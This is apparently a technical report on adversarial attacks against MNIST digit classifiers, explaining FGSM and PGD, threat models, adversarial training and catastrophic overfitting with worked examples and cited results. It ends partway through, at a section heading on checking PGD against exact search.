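# Adversarial attacks on MNIST classifiers: FGSM, PGD, APGD-DLR and Square Attack compared

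## Digit classifiers and what the attacker is allowed to do

An adversarial attack on an image classifier changes an image by a small, limited amount so that the classifier gives it a wrong label. The changed image is called an adversarial example. Researchers also call these attacks evasion attacks because they alter only the inputs to a trained model. Much of the work on them uses MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits on which ordinary neural networks make very few mistakes.

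This report compares four attacks on MNIST networks. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) changes all pixels in a single step, using the gradient, the rate at which the network's error grows with each pixel. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of the same kind. APGD-DLR is a form of PGD that sets its own step size and maximises a different measure of error, the Difference of Logits Ratio. Square Attack uses no gradient. It changes randomly placed square patches of the image and keeps the changes that bring the network's scores closer to a mistake.

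Attacks of this kind on MNIST go back to 2013, when *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017) was first published. Biggio and colleagues trained a linear support vector machine (a classifier with a flat boundary between two classes) to tell a 3 from a 7. They then changed an image of a 3 step by step along the gradient until the classifier labelled it a 7, although it only weakly resembled one. They capped the total change at 5,000 grey levels, about 2.5% of the maximum possible across 784 pixels with 255 levels each. *AdversariaLib* (2016), a software library for such tests, includes the same demonstration.

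Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They reduced the accuracy of six MNIST models to 0% on the training images, with an average root-mean-square change per pixel of 0.058 to 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, but the classifier still got 51% of them right, so the direction of a change evidently matters far more than its size.

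### Digits, logits and losses

An MNIST image is a 28 by 28 grid of 784 greyscale pixels. Dividing the raw values by 255 puts every pixel in the interval [0, 1], where 0 is the black background and 1 is a fully white stroke. The standard dataset has 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images in ten classes, one for each digit. The test set originally had 60,000 images, but 50,000 were lost until *Cold Case* (2019) reconstructed them. On the usual 10,000, each image accounts for 0.01 percentage points of accuracy.

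For each image the network computes ten raw scores, the logits z_0 to z_9, and its label is the class with the highest logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that sum to 1:

p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z_0) + … + exp(z_9))

Training usually minimises the cross-entropy (CE) loss, −ln p_y, where y is the correct class. The invented example below shows a 3 before and after an attack.

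| Class | Logit before | Probability before | Logit after | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (correct) | 5.0 | 0.833 | 3.5 | 0.340 |
| 8 | 3.0 | 0.113 | 4.0 | 0.560 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 0.015 | 1.0 | 0.028 |
| each of the other seven | 0.0 | 0.006 | 0.0 | 0.010 |

The cross-entropy loss rises from 0.18 to 1.08, and the predicted label changes from 3 to 8 because the logit for 8 is now the highest.

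### The attack as an optimisation problem

Write x for the original image and x′ for the changed one. The attacker looks for an x′ that meets these conditions:

- the highest logit of x′ belongs to a class other than y;
- |x′_i − x_i| ≤ ε for every pixel i;
- 0 ≤ x′_i ≤ 1 for every pixel i.

The number ε limits the size of the perturbation. With ε fixed, an attack on each image either succeeds or fails, and an evaluator can count the successes. Szegedy and colleagues had earlier searched instead for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong label.

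The condition on the label is hard to optimise directly. The label is a step function of the pixels, and a tiny change to the image nearly always leaves it the same. Its gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere and can't be used to decide how to change the image, so attackers replace the label with a smooth surrogate loss L. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, write the task as maximising L over all images that respect both pixel limits, with L chosen so that a high value pushes the image out of its correct class.

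The CE loss is an imperfect proxy for a wrong label. With ten classes, a loss below log 2 ≈ 0.69 means that the correct class has more than half the probability, so the label is right. A loss above log 10 ≈ 2.30 means that the correct class has less than a tenth, so some other class has more and the label is wrong. Between those values, the label can be right or wrong. If the correct class has probability 0.40 and the other nine share the rest equally, the label is right at a loss of 0.92. If the correct class has 0.45 and a single other class has 0.55, the label is wrong at a loss of only 0.80. An attack can therefore raise the CE loss without making the label wrong. On a very confident network, the gradient of this loss can also shrink to nothing, as discussed in the section on gradient masking.

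The choice of surrogate loss measurably affects an attack's results. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) compared seven surrogate losses on 1,000 MNIST images, using attacks designed to find the smallest successful change. When they aimed at the hardest wrong class for each image, one version of the attack succeeded every time with both cross-entropy and a loss based on the difference between two logits, but the average change had Euclidean length 7.76 with the first and 6.03 with the second. Their attacks weigh the loss against the size of the change, while the attacks compared here set a fixed limit on that size, so the gap may not carry over in full.

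The two pixel limits together leave less room than ε alone suggests. The standard value for MNIST is ε = 0.3, and pixel i can then move only within

[max(0, x_i − 0.3), min(1, x_i + 0.3)].

At ε = 0.3, a black background pixel (0) can move only within [0, 0.3] and a full stroke pixel (1) only within [0.7, 1]. A mid-grey pixel (0.5), such as one at the edge of a stroke, can move within [0.2, 0.8], a range twice as wide. Pixels that started black always stay at least 0.4 away from pixels that started white, which is one reason MNIST is an unusual test. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) point out in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* that the test is meaningless above ε = 0.5, because the attacker can turn any image into a uniform grey.

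### The threat model

A robustness figure means little without a threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows and may change. For the attacks compared here, the threat model specifies the norm, ε, the attacker's goal and the attacker's access to the classifier.

A norm measures the size of the attacker's change to an image. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel, and the ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change. An ℓ∞ limit of 0.3 allows all 784 pixels to change by up to 0.3 at once, so the ℓ2 length can reach 0.3 × 28 = 8.4. The same limit does not allow even one pixel to change from black to white, although that change has an ℓ2 length of only 1. Carlini and Wagner say that no such norm matches human perception perfectly and decline to say which is best.

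Researchers usually set ε low enough that the true label stays the same throughout the allowed region. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2021), a public ranking of robust models, follows this practice and adds that robustness to such small changes is necessary but not sufficient.

A targeted attack must make the classifier predict one chosen wrong digit. An untargeted attack is easier because any wrong digit counts as a success. An attacker can also carry out an untargeted attack by running a targeted attack for each of the nine wrong digits and keeping any that succeeds.

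The four attacks differ most in the access to the model they require. A white-box attacker can read the network's weights and compute gradients, which FGSM, PGD and APGD-DLR all require. A score-based attacker can only submit images and read the ten class scores, which is all Square Attack needs. Some attackers see only the predicted label. Others cannot use the model at all while they prepare the attack, so they train a substitute, attack that, and hope the adversarial examples transfer to the target.

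Transfer can work well. In an experiment on malicious-PDF detectors, Biggio and colleagues trained substitutes on 100 samples labelled by the target and evaded the target almost as often as with full knowledge of it. On MNIST, Szegedy and colleagues found that between 2% and 87.1% of the examples made for one model also misled another, depending on the pair. The taxonomy from NIST (2025), the American standards institute, lists white-box attacks, black-box attacks and transferability under separate headings.

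### Adversarial training and the Madry network

The best-known defence is to train on attacked images. Szegedy and colleagues added a changing pool of adversarial examples to the training data of a small MNIST network and got its error on ordinary test images below 1.2%, compared with 1.6% using a standard penalty on large weights. But each example required a computationally heavy constrained optimisation, and Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy called the method impractical for that reason in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), which introduced FGSM.

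Mądry and colleagues gave adversarial training its usual form as a min-max problem:

minimise over θ the average over (x, y) of [ the maximum over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ stands for the weights of the network and δ for any change within the limit. The inner maximum is the attack and the outer minimum is the training. Each training step takes a batch of images, attacks them using the current weights, and then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the attacked versions. Danskin's theorem justifies this adjustment because it shows that the gradient of the loss at the worst-case image can be used to reduce the worst-case loss. The theorem's assumptions fail for real networks, whose derivatives jump at some points, and the attack finds only an approximate maximum. Mądry and colleagues acknowledge both problems and rely on the fact that the loss on attacked images still fell steadily in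 training.

A small loss at the true inner maximum would guarantee that no allowed change succeeds. If the attack used in training misses the worst image, a low training loss does not guarantee that the network resists that image. Network size also matters. When Mądry and colleagues trained very small networks against PGD, some ended up giving every image the same label, although they could learn the task when trained on clean images.

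Their primary MNIST model, the Madry network, is the main target in the comparisons that follow. It has two convolutional layers with 32 and 64 filters, each followed by 2 × 2 max-pooling (which keeps the largest value in each block of four), and then a fully connected layer of 1,024 units. Mądry and colleagues trained it at ε = 0.3 against PGD with 40 steps of size 0.01. The same architecture trained on clean images reaches 99.2% accuracy on the test set and drops to 6.4% under FGSM. Adversarial training lowers clean accuracy to 98.8% but raises accuracy under FGSM to 95.6%.

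The team also invited outsiders to break the model. Their *mnist challenge* page (2017) set the same limit of 0.3 per pixel, and at first the team withheld the weights so that only transfer attacks were possible. The page lists FGSM at 96.36%, slightly above the figure in the paper, but readers can infer little about the attacks from differences that small between sources. In *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-based Adversarial Examples*, Sharma and Chen replaced the ℓ∞ limit with a penalty on the sum of all pixel changes and found adversarial examples that transfer to the model. Their result doesn't contradict the ℓ∞ figures, because it uses a different threat model, but it shows that the claim behind those figures is narrow.

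Researchers have tested new attacks on this network for years, which makes it convenient for comparison. However, Croce and colleagues warn that some attacks may now be too closely tailored to it and the few other standard targets.

### Robust accuracy and its bounds

Robust accuracy is, strictly, the share of test images that the network classifies correctly under every allowed change. Images that it misclassifies without an attack count as failures. Nobody can try every change, and computing the exact value is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, so it is practical only for small models. Evaluators therefore run an attack and report the share of images that the network still classifies correctly.

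That share is an upper bound on the network's true robust accuracy. Anyone can confirm a successful attack by feeding the changed image to the network, but a failed attack doesn't prove that the image is safe, because another method, or the same one from another starting point, might have succeeded. The Madry network keeps 93.2% accuracy under 40 steps of PGD. With 100 steps and 20 restarts (runs from different random starting points), PGD finds adversarial examples for about 390 more of the 10,000 images, which lowers the accuracy to 89.3%. The network's true robust accuracy is therefore 89.3% or less.

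Testing a defence only against weak attacks can greatly overstate its robustness. Defensive distillation, which trains a second network on the softened output probabilities of a first, cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner then found adversarial examples for every image they tested against distilled networks.

A certificate is a mathematical proof that no change within ε can alter the label a network gives an image. The share of test images that are both correctly classified and certified is a lower bound on robust accuracy. This bound is often far too low, especially for networks that were not trained for certification, because an image without a proof may still be safe. FGSM, PGD, APGD-DLR and Square Attack each give an upper bound, so the attack that leaves the lowest accuracy on a given network gives the closest estimate of the four. If the lower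 bound were 80% and the best attack left 89% of the images correctly classified, robust accuracy would lie between those two figures.

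## FGSM: one step along the sign of the gradient

FGSM computes the gradient of the loss once, then moves every pixel by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss. It needs only one forward and one backward pass through the network, so it requires the least computation of the four attacks.

### Deriving the step

Write g for the gradient of the loss L at the original image x, so that g_i is the rate at which the loss grows as pixel i gets brighter. For a small change δ,

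L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g·δ = L(x) + g_1 δ_1 + … + g_784 δ_784

FGSM treats this approximation as if it held across the whole allowed region. Since L(x) does not depend on δ, the attacker only has to maximise the sum g·δ while keeping every |δ_i| at or below ε. Each term of the sum involves a single pixel, and the limit applies to each pixel separately, so the attacker can solve for the pixels one at a time. The largest possible value of g_i δ_i is ε|g_i|. The attacker gets it by setting δ_i to +ε where g_i is positive and to −ε where g_i is negative. The result is

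δ = ε sign(g)

predicted gain in loss = ε (|g_1| + … + |g_784|)

For an invented three-pixel image with gradient entries 2, −0.5 and 0.01, and ε = 0.3, the step is (+0.3, −0.3, +0.3) and the predicted gain in loss is 0.6 + 0.15 + 0.003 = 0.753. The third pixel adds almost nothing to the gain but moves as far as the first. An ℓ2 limit would instead restrict the pixels' combined change, and the best step would be proportional to g.

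### How small changes add up

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* derives the method from a linear model. If a score is w·x, its gradient is simply w, and the FGSM step raises the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. With n weights of average size m, that is εmn. For 784 weights of average size 0.01 and ε = 0.25, the score moves by

0.25 × 0.01 × 784 = 1.96

although no pixel moves by more than 0.25. In the worked example of the previous section, the logit of the 3 led that of the 8 by 2.0, so a shift of 1.96 in the difference between them would nearly erase the lead.

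Random changes of the same size affect the score far less. If every weight is +0.01 or −0.01 and each pixel moves by +0.25 or −0.25 at random, the changes mostly cancel, and the score moves by 0 on average with a standard deviation of 0.25 × 0.01 × √784 = 0.07. The FGSM step moves the score by 28 times that standard deviation. Its effect grows in proportion to the number of pixels, while the typical effect of random noise grows only with the square root of that number.

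On MNIST the attacker can't achieve the full shift of 1.96, because the changed pixels must also stay in [0, 1]. Most MNIST pixels are close to 0 or 1 and can move freely in only one direction. Where the gradient points the other way, clipping to this range cancels nearly all of the change. If the signs of the weights were unrelated to the pixel values, clipping would cancel about half the changes and leave a shift of about 0.98, but the actual share varies from image to image.

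The original formula contains no clipping. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, clip every pixel to [0, 1] after the step:

x′ = clip(x + ε sign(g), 0, 1)

Clipping lowers the gain, but the derivation still holds. Under both limits, the best value for a pixel is still one end of its allowed interval, which is where the clipped step puts it.

### The first results on MNIST

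The 2014 experiments used ε = 0.25. The simplest tested a logistic regression model that separates 3s from 7s. The model's loss depends on the image only through one linear score, so FGSM finds the exact worst-case change within the ε limit. FGSM raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%.

With all ten digits, a softmax classifier with no hidden layer misclassified 99.9% of the FGSM images, with an average confidence of 79.3%. A maxout network, whose hidden units each output the largest of several linear functions, misclassified 89.4%, but its average confidence was 97.6%. An ensemble of twelve maxout networks still misclassified 91.1% when the attack used the gradient of the whole ensemble.

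*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* uses these results to argue about why adversarial examples exist. Earlier explanations had blamed extreme nonlinearity and overfitting. The paper proposes the opposite: networks behave too much like linear models, and in 784 dimensions a linear model is easy to push over a boundary. Three observations support this:

- As ε grows along the FGSM direction, the logits of a maxout network change in nearly straight segments, and the wrong labels fill a wide continuous range of ε and not scattered pockets.
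- When a maxout network and a shallow softmax classifier both misread an image made to fool the maxout network, they chose the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time. This is what one would expect if both had learned similar linear weights.
- A radial basis function (RBF) network, which responds strongly only near stored points, had an error rate of 55.4% under FGSM, but its average confidence in its mistakes was just 1.2%.

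The argument establishes that linear behaviour is enough to produce adversarial examples, but not that it is necessary. The paper states that its hypothesis does not explain every mistake that carries over between models. Mądry and colleagues later found successful perturbations whose inner product with the gradient was negative. A linear model of the loss would have predicted that these perturbations lower the loss, and FGSM can never find them.

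### Where a single step fails

The gradient at x describes the loss only near x, and a step of ε = 0.3 can be too large for that linear approximation to hold. Suppose that the loss changes by t − 5t² after a step of length t along the FGSM direction. The slope at the start is 1, so the linear approximation predicts a gain of 0.3 for the full step. But the loss peaks at t = 0.1, where the gain is 0.05, and then falls. At t = 0.3 the change is 0.3 − 0.45 = −0.15, so the full step leaves the image with a lower loss than it had before the attack. FGSM can't correct for this because it computes the gradient only once, whereas PGD recomputes it after each of many smaller steps.

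How much the curvature of the loss weakens FGSM depends on ε and on the network. Mądry and colleagues note that when ε is small, the loss is often close enough to linear that FGSM finds nearly the same adversarial images as PGD. FGSM did well on their undefended MNIST network even at ε = 0.3, but curvature weakens it more on adversarially trained networks such as the Madry network, where it fails on some images for which PGD finds an adversarial example.

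### Training against FGSM alone

Because FGSM takes little compute, it was the natural attack to train against. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* describes training that gives equal weight to the loss on clean images and the loss on their FGSM versions. This lowered the maxout network's error under FGSM from 89.4% to 17.9%, although its average confidence in the remaining mistakes was still 81.4%. Error on clean test images also fell, from 0.94% for the original network without adversarial training to an average of 0.78% for the best adversarially trained setup, which used a larger network. Training with random noise did not give similar protection, as a network trained on images with every pixel randomly shifted by +ε or −ε still misclassified 86.2% of FGSM images.

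In the paper, FGSM images made with the old, undefended network fooled the new one 19.6% of the time, slightly more often than images made with the new network's own gradient (17.9%). In hindsight this looks suspicious, because an attacker with full access should do at least as well as one who works from a substitute. If the attacker with full access does worse, the gradient may have become a poor guide to adversarial examples that still exist.

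Mądry and colleagues later trained MNIST networks of several sizes on FGSM images at ε = 0.3. The networks did poorly on clean images and had no resistance to PGD. The team attributes this to label leaking, in which FGSM produces such a restricted set of images that a network can overfit to them. The attacker uses the correct label to compute the gradient, so the pattern of plus and minus signs depends on that label, and a network can learn to recognise the pattern instead of the digit.

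Tramèr and colleagues describe the problem as a flaw in the training objective. When FGSM stands in for the true inner maximum, a network can reach the same low training loss either by becoming robust to every allowed change or by developing a loss surface that bends sharply near each training image. In the second case, the FGSM step produces a harmless image. In their experiments, the training weakened the attack itself, since even undefended networks easily classified single-step images made against networks trained this way.

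On Inception v3, a large network for classifying photographs, single-step training reduced the average cosine similarity between the single-step and multi-step perturbations from 0.13 to 0.02 and raised the average length of the gradient from 0.10 to 0.17. The gradient had therefore stopped pointing towards the worst images, though it had not vanished. Taking a small random step before computing the gradient escaped the sharply curved area and made the single-step attack much stronger.

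In *Single-step Adversarial training with Dropout Scheduling*, Vivek and Babu (2020) tracked the ratio of a network's loss on FGSM images to its loss on the same images before the attack, during single-step adversarial training on MNIST at ε = 0.3. The ratio rose at first, then fell quickly, and after about 2,000 iterations it dropped below 1, which means the attack was lowering the loss from then on. Over the same period, the network's loss on FGSM images made with a separate, normally trained network started to rise, so the network was not becoming robust to FGSM images in general. When they trained against a multi-step attack instead, the ratio levelled off and stayed high.

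### Catastrophic overfitting

On larger problems, accuracy under PGD can drop abruptly to about zero, often within a single epoch (one pass over the training data), while accuracy under FGSM stays high or even rises. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) called this catastrophic overfitting in *Fast is better than free*. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) stresses that the network overfits to the weak attack, not to the training images, and reproduces the failure with a different one-step attack.

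Wong and colleagues also proposed a simple remedy, which is to start each FGSM step from a random point in the allowed region. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, a network trained with plain FGSM at ε = 8/255 had 85.18% accuracy on clean images and 0.00% under PGD. The random start raised accuracy under PGD to 44.01%, but doubling the step size to 16/255 brought it back to 0.00%.

In *Robust Single-step Adversarial Training with Regularizer*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2021) tested the same methods on MNIST at ε = 0.3. They trained most of the networks for 50 epochs, repeated each experiment three times, and attacked with PGD, using 20 or 40 steps of size 0.1 and 10 restarts. The table gives the mean accuracy over the three runs, and the standard deviation where it is above 1 point.

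| Training method | Clean images | PGD, 20 steps | PGD, 40 steps | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 97.53% | 39.31% (± 20.68) | 12.45% (± 12.15) | 481 s |
| FGSM with random start | 98.52% | 42.60% (± 12.47) | 11.19% (± 6.52) | 491 s |
| FGSM with gradient alignment | 99.05% | 91.42% | 75.94% (± 3.23) | 634 s |
| FGSM with a PGD penalty | 98.35% | 93.77% | 90.83% | 627 s |
| "Free" training | 98.49% | 92.90% | 90.06% | 175 s |
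| PGD, 40 steps | 99.16% | 94.72% | 92.52% | 3,652 s |

Gradient alignment adds a penalty that keeps the gradients at nearby points similar. Xie and colleagues propose a PGD penalty that compares the logits for the FGSM and PGD versions of one image per batch. "Free" training repeats each batch several times and carries the perturbation from one repeat to the next.

Clean accuracy does not reveal the collapse, since the two networks that collapse score within two points of the one trained on PGD. The random start that helped on CIFAR-10 did not help on MNIST at this length of training. It may only postpone the collapse, because in the CIFAR-10 runs of Xie and colleagues, plain FGSM training collapsed at around epoch 30 and training with a random start at around epoch 180. Results also vary greatly between MNIST runs, so a single run is weak evidence of how badly FGSM training will fail. The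 table does not include accuracy under FGSM, so it shows the collapse under PGD but not the false appearance of robustness.

Doubling the number of PGD steps from 20 to 40 lowers the accuracy of the PGD-trained network by about 2 points and that of the FGSM-trained network by about 27. An evaluator who stopped at 20 steps would have overestimated the FGSM-trained network's robustness by a factor of three.

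### What recent work says about the cause

Researchers still disagree about why the collapse happens. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, write that a systematic explanation was still missing, and propose one that resembles label leaking. They compare a collapsed network to one with a backdoor, a hidden response to a particular trigger pattern. They argue that the FGSM perturbation contains patterns specific to each class, which the network uses as triggers. One of their CIFAR-10 networks, trained at ε = 16/255 with a random start, finished with 76.62% accuracy under FGSM and 0.00% under 10 steps of PGD. When they added a training term that pushes each perturbation away from the average for its class, the network no longer collapsed and finished with 33.99% under PGD. Removing the supposed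 cause also removed the effect, which is stronger evidence than a correlation, although the extra term may have changed other things.

In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, Pan (2026) attributes the collapse of FGSM training to drift in the weights. In FGSM training on CIFAR-10, accuracy under 10-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5% in one epoch. In a repeat run with weights saved every 100 batches, PGD accuracy fell from 44% to 11% between two consecutive saves, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80% and the cosine between the FGSM and PGD directions fell from 0.82 to 0.00. A running average of the weights stayed robust throughout the collapse. Along a straight line from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones, the training loss varied by at most 7.5%, while 69 to 77% of the robustness disappeared. Minimizing the training loss therefore does almost nothing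 to correct the drift.

Pan prevented the collapse by combining a modified training method with resetting the weights to their running average. The resets failed with plain FGSM training, where the weights drift in a steady direction and the average eventually follows. So the flat training loss explains why the network doesn't recover, but it doesn't fully explain why the weights start drifting in that direction under plain FGSM training.

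Pan describes the FGSM step as having no effect after the collapse, so that the network in practice trains on clean images, while Zhao and colleagues describe it as supplying a signal that the network uses. The MNIST ratio that Vivek and Babu measured fits Zhao and colleagues' account somewhat better, because it fell below 1, and a step with no effect would leave it at about 1. But the ratio might also have fallen just because a network trained on attacked images does worse on clean ones.

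Other recent papers describe what accompanies the collapse:

- *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) finds a few training images whose loss falls under the attack even before the collapse, and prevents it with a penalty on such cases.
- *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) links the onset to gradients concentrated in a few pixels. FGSM fits such gradients badly, since it moves every pixel equally far.
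- *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports that the network almost completely loses the features that several classes share.
- *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?* (2025) finds that FGSM training from scratch still ends near zero under PGD, while fine-tuning a pretrained network at the same ε remains stable.

Most of this evidence comes from colour photographs at much smaller ε, so it applies to MNIST only indirectly. However, one of Pan's measurements closely matches the MNIST table. After the collapse, accuracy under three-step PGD rose to 86%, but ten-step PGD broke the same network.

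## PGD: repeated steps inside the allowed region

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many FGSM steps of a smaller size and computes a new gradient before each one. If a step takes the image outside the allowed region, PGD moves it back in. The method is called "descent" because raising the loss is equivalent to lowering its negative.

On the curved loss t − 5t² from the previous section, the full FGSM step overshoots the peak, but ten PGD steps of 0.01 reach it exactly.

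### The algorithm

For an image x with correct label y, PGD with K steps of size α runs as follows:

1. Draw a random number between −ε and ε for each pixel, add it to x, and clip the result to [0, 1]. This gives the starting image x^(0).
2. Compute the gradient g of the loss at the current image x^(k).
3. Take a signed step: u = x^(k) + α sign(g).
4. Project u onto the allowed region to get x^(k+1).
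5. Run the network on x^(k+1). If the label is wrong, keep the image and stop.
6. Otherwise go back to line 2, until K steps are complete.

PGD with one step of size ε and no random start is FGSM. The code on the *mnist challenge* page has a setting that turns off the random start, so the attack begins at x.

Implementations differ on line 5. The one in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* (Gowal, Uesato et al., 2019) keeps the best image found so far and can stop at the first wrong label. An attack that checks only the last image can miss an earlier success, because a fixed-size step sometimes lowers the loss.

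### Projection

The projection of u is the allowed image closest to it in Euclidean distance. Under an ℓ∞ limit it is easy to compute. The squared distance is a sum with one term per pixel, and each pixel has its own allowed interval, so the attacker can find the closest value for each pixel separately. A value inside the interval stays as it is, and a value outside moves to the nearer end:

x^(k+1)_i = clip(u_i, max(0, x_i − ε), min(1, x_i + ε))

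The interval is always centred on the original pixel x_i, so the changes from many small steps cannot add up to more than ε.

An ℓ2 limit requires a different step and a different projection. The attacker divides the gradient by its length, so that the whole step has length α, and then shrinks the total change if it has become too long:

u = x^(k) + α g / ‖g‖₂

x^(k+1) = x + (u − x) · min(1, ε / ‖u − x‖₂)

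If the total change to two pixels is (0.6, 0.8), its ℓ2 length is 1. With ε = 0.5, the projection halves both entries to (0.3, 0.4). The attacker then clips the pixels to [0, 1]. Clipping can't break the ℓ2 limit, because the original pixel also lies in [0, 1] and clipping only moves the new value closer to it. *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* (2019) reports an MNIST case where PGD under an ℓ2 limit overstated robust accuracy by 50.4%.

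### One pixel through several steps

When ε = 0.3, a mid-grey pixel with value 0.5 has the allowed interval [0.2, 0.8]. In this example, the step size is α = 0.01, the random start puts the pixel at 0.785, and the gradient has the signs shown below.

| Step | Sign of the gradient | Value after the step | Value after projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | + | 0.795 | 0.795 |
| 2 | + | 0.805 | 0.800 |
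| 3 | + | 0.810 | 0.800 |
| 4 | − | 0.790 | 0.790 |
| 5 | − | 0.780 | 0.780 |

The pixel is at 0.800 before both step 3 and step 4, but the sign of its gradient changes. The gradient for one pixel depends on all the pixels in the image, and step 3 changed the other 783.

Like FGSM, PGD uses only the sign of each gradient entry. Mądry and colleagues use the sign because it makes the step size easier to choose.

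### Steps and step size belong together

Forty steps of 0.01 can move a pixel by at most 0.4, but the full interval from −0.3 to +0.3 is 0.6 wide. A mid-grey pixel that starts more than 0.1 below its original value therefore can't reach the upper end in 40 steps, even if the gradient points upwards every time. With a uniformly random start, a mid-grey pixel has a one-in-three chance of starting that low.

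Black and white pixels have intervals only 0.3 wide, which 30 steps of 0.01 can cross. Most MNIST pixels are close to black or white, so taking only 40 steps restricts the attack less than the figure of 60 suggests. Grey pixels along the edges of strokes may not get far enough, but only if they start too far from the value the attack is pushing them toward.

A step count is therefore hard to interpret without the step size. Gowal and colleagues give about ε/10 as the typical fixed step. Here that is 0.03, which crosses the full interval in 20 steps. Larger steps cross it faster but overshoot when the best value lies inside the interval. Croce and Hein found that the loss usually stops rising after a few iterations whatever the fixed step size, a problem that Auto-PGD addresses.

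### What restarts add and what they cost

PGD climbs to a nearby peak of the loss, and the starting point determines which one. Gowal and colleagues illustrate this with a one-pixel image and a linear classifier with three classes. Increasing the pixel's value raises the logit of one wrong class, but never above the logit of the correct class. Decreasing it raises the other wrong class's logit far enough to change the label. The loss is the highest wrong-class logit minus the correct one, and it has a valley in the middle of the allowed range. A run that starts above the valley ends at an image the classifier still labels correctly, so PGD succeeds only when it starts below. A random start does so half the time, so at least one of two independent runs succeeds with probability 75%.

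They repeated the experiment on a million random linear classifiers with three classes. Where an adversarial example existed, PGD with two restarts found one 96.16% of the time. The rate fell to 92.39% when only one of the two wrong classes was in the allowed region. FGSM finds the exact worst case for a linear classifier with two classes, but with three classes a gradient attack can get stuck even on a linear classifier.

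An evaluator who uses restarts counts an image as broken if any run succeeds. If each run succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then N runs succeed with probability

1 − (1 − p)^N

If each PGD run breaks an image with probability p, the chance that at least one of N = 20 independent runs breaks it is 88% when p = 0.1, 18% when p = 0.01 and 2% when p = 0.001. Restarts therefore help much more with images that PGD breaks fairly often than with images that it almost never breaks.

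Each PGD step takes one forward and one backward pass through the network. An attack with 100 steps and 20 restarts therefore needs up to 2,000 pairs of passes per image, while FGSM needs one. Stopping at the first success saves little computation on a robust network, because the attack runs all 2,000 steps on every image where it fails. If it fails on 89% of 10,000 images, those images alone require about 17.8 million pairs of passes.

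Some ways of varying the search take less computation. *WITCHcraft* (Chiang, Geiping and colleagues, 2019) draws the step size at random and reports better results than ordinary PGD on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with no extra computation. During adversarial training, Mądry and colleagues run PGD only once per batch, because each image gets a new random start the next time it comes up.

### The loss landscape

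The loss of a neural network is a complicated function of the pixels, and earlier researchers had expected its maximum within the allowed region to be too hard to find. Mądry and colleagues tested this by running PGD from many starting points on both normally and adversarially trained networks.

"Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" reports 20 runs of PGD on each of several images, with each run starting at a uniformly random point in the allowed region. The loss rose in much the same way in every run and soon levelled off. The final loss was much lower on adversarially trained networks than on networks given standard training.

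They then took five MNIST images and ran PGD from 100,000 random points around each, continuing until the loss stopped rising. For each image the final losses were tightly clustered, with no outliers. Five CIFAR-10 images gave the same result.

The final images themselves were far apart. The distances between them were close to those between random points in the region. For two uniformly random points at ε = 0.3, the root-mean-square distance is

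√(784 × 2 × 0.6² / 12) ≈ 6.9

if one ignores the limits at 0 and 1. The angles between the end points were close to 90°, as one would expect of unrelated directions in 784 dimensions. PGD had therefore reached many different peaks of similar height.

Mądry and colleagues also measured the loss along straight lines between pairs of peaks. It was highest at the two ends and dipped in the middle, but even there it was considerably higher than at a random point.

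### The first-order conjecture

Mądry and colleagues conjecture from these results that no attack restricted to gradients of the loss with respect to the input will find significantly better maxima than PGD. Such attacks are called first-order because they use only first derivatives. If the conjecture is true, a network that withstands PGD also withstands every other first-order attack.

Mądry and colleagues compare defending against first-order attacks to modern cryptography, which protects only against attackers with limited computing time. Nearly all large optimisation problems in machine learning are solved with first-order methods, so a defence against all first-order attacks would cover most attacks in practice. They call PGD an "optimal" first-order adversary in one version of the paper and call it "reliable" in another.

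Clustered end points show that PGD's results are consistent, but all 100,000 runs on an image use the same rule and the same kind of start, so they can all miss the same peak. If one start in a million led to a much higher loss, 100,000 starts would miss it about 90% of the time. Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments do not rule out isolated maxima with much larger values, but argue that other first-order methods would also have trouble finding them.

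Two PGD runs on the same image can also end with similar losses but different labels, because a small difference in loss decides whether the attack succeeds when both losses are close to the point where the label changes. The shape of the loss curve is no better a guide to robustness than the final loss. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, recorded PGD runs on 3,000 correctly classified images per network from Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures in the MNIST format. Adversarially trained networks with substantially different robust accuracy had similar average loss curves. The number of steps before the label changed distinguished these networks better.

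### Checking PGD against exact search

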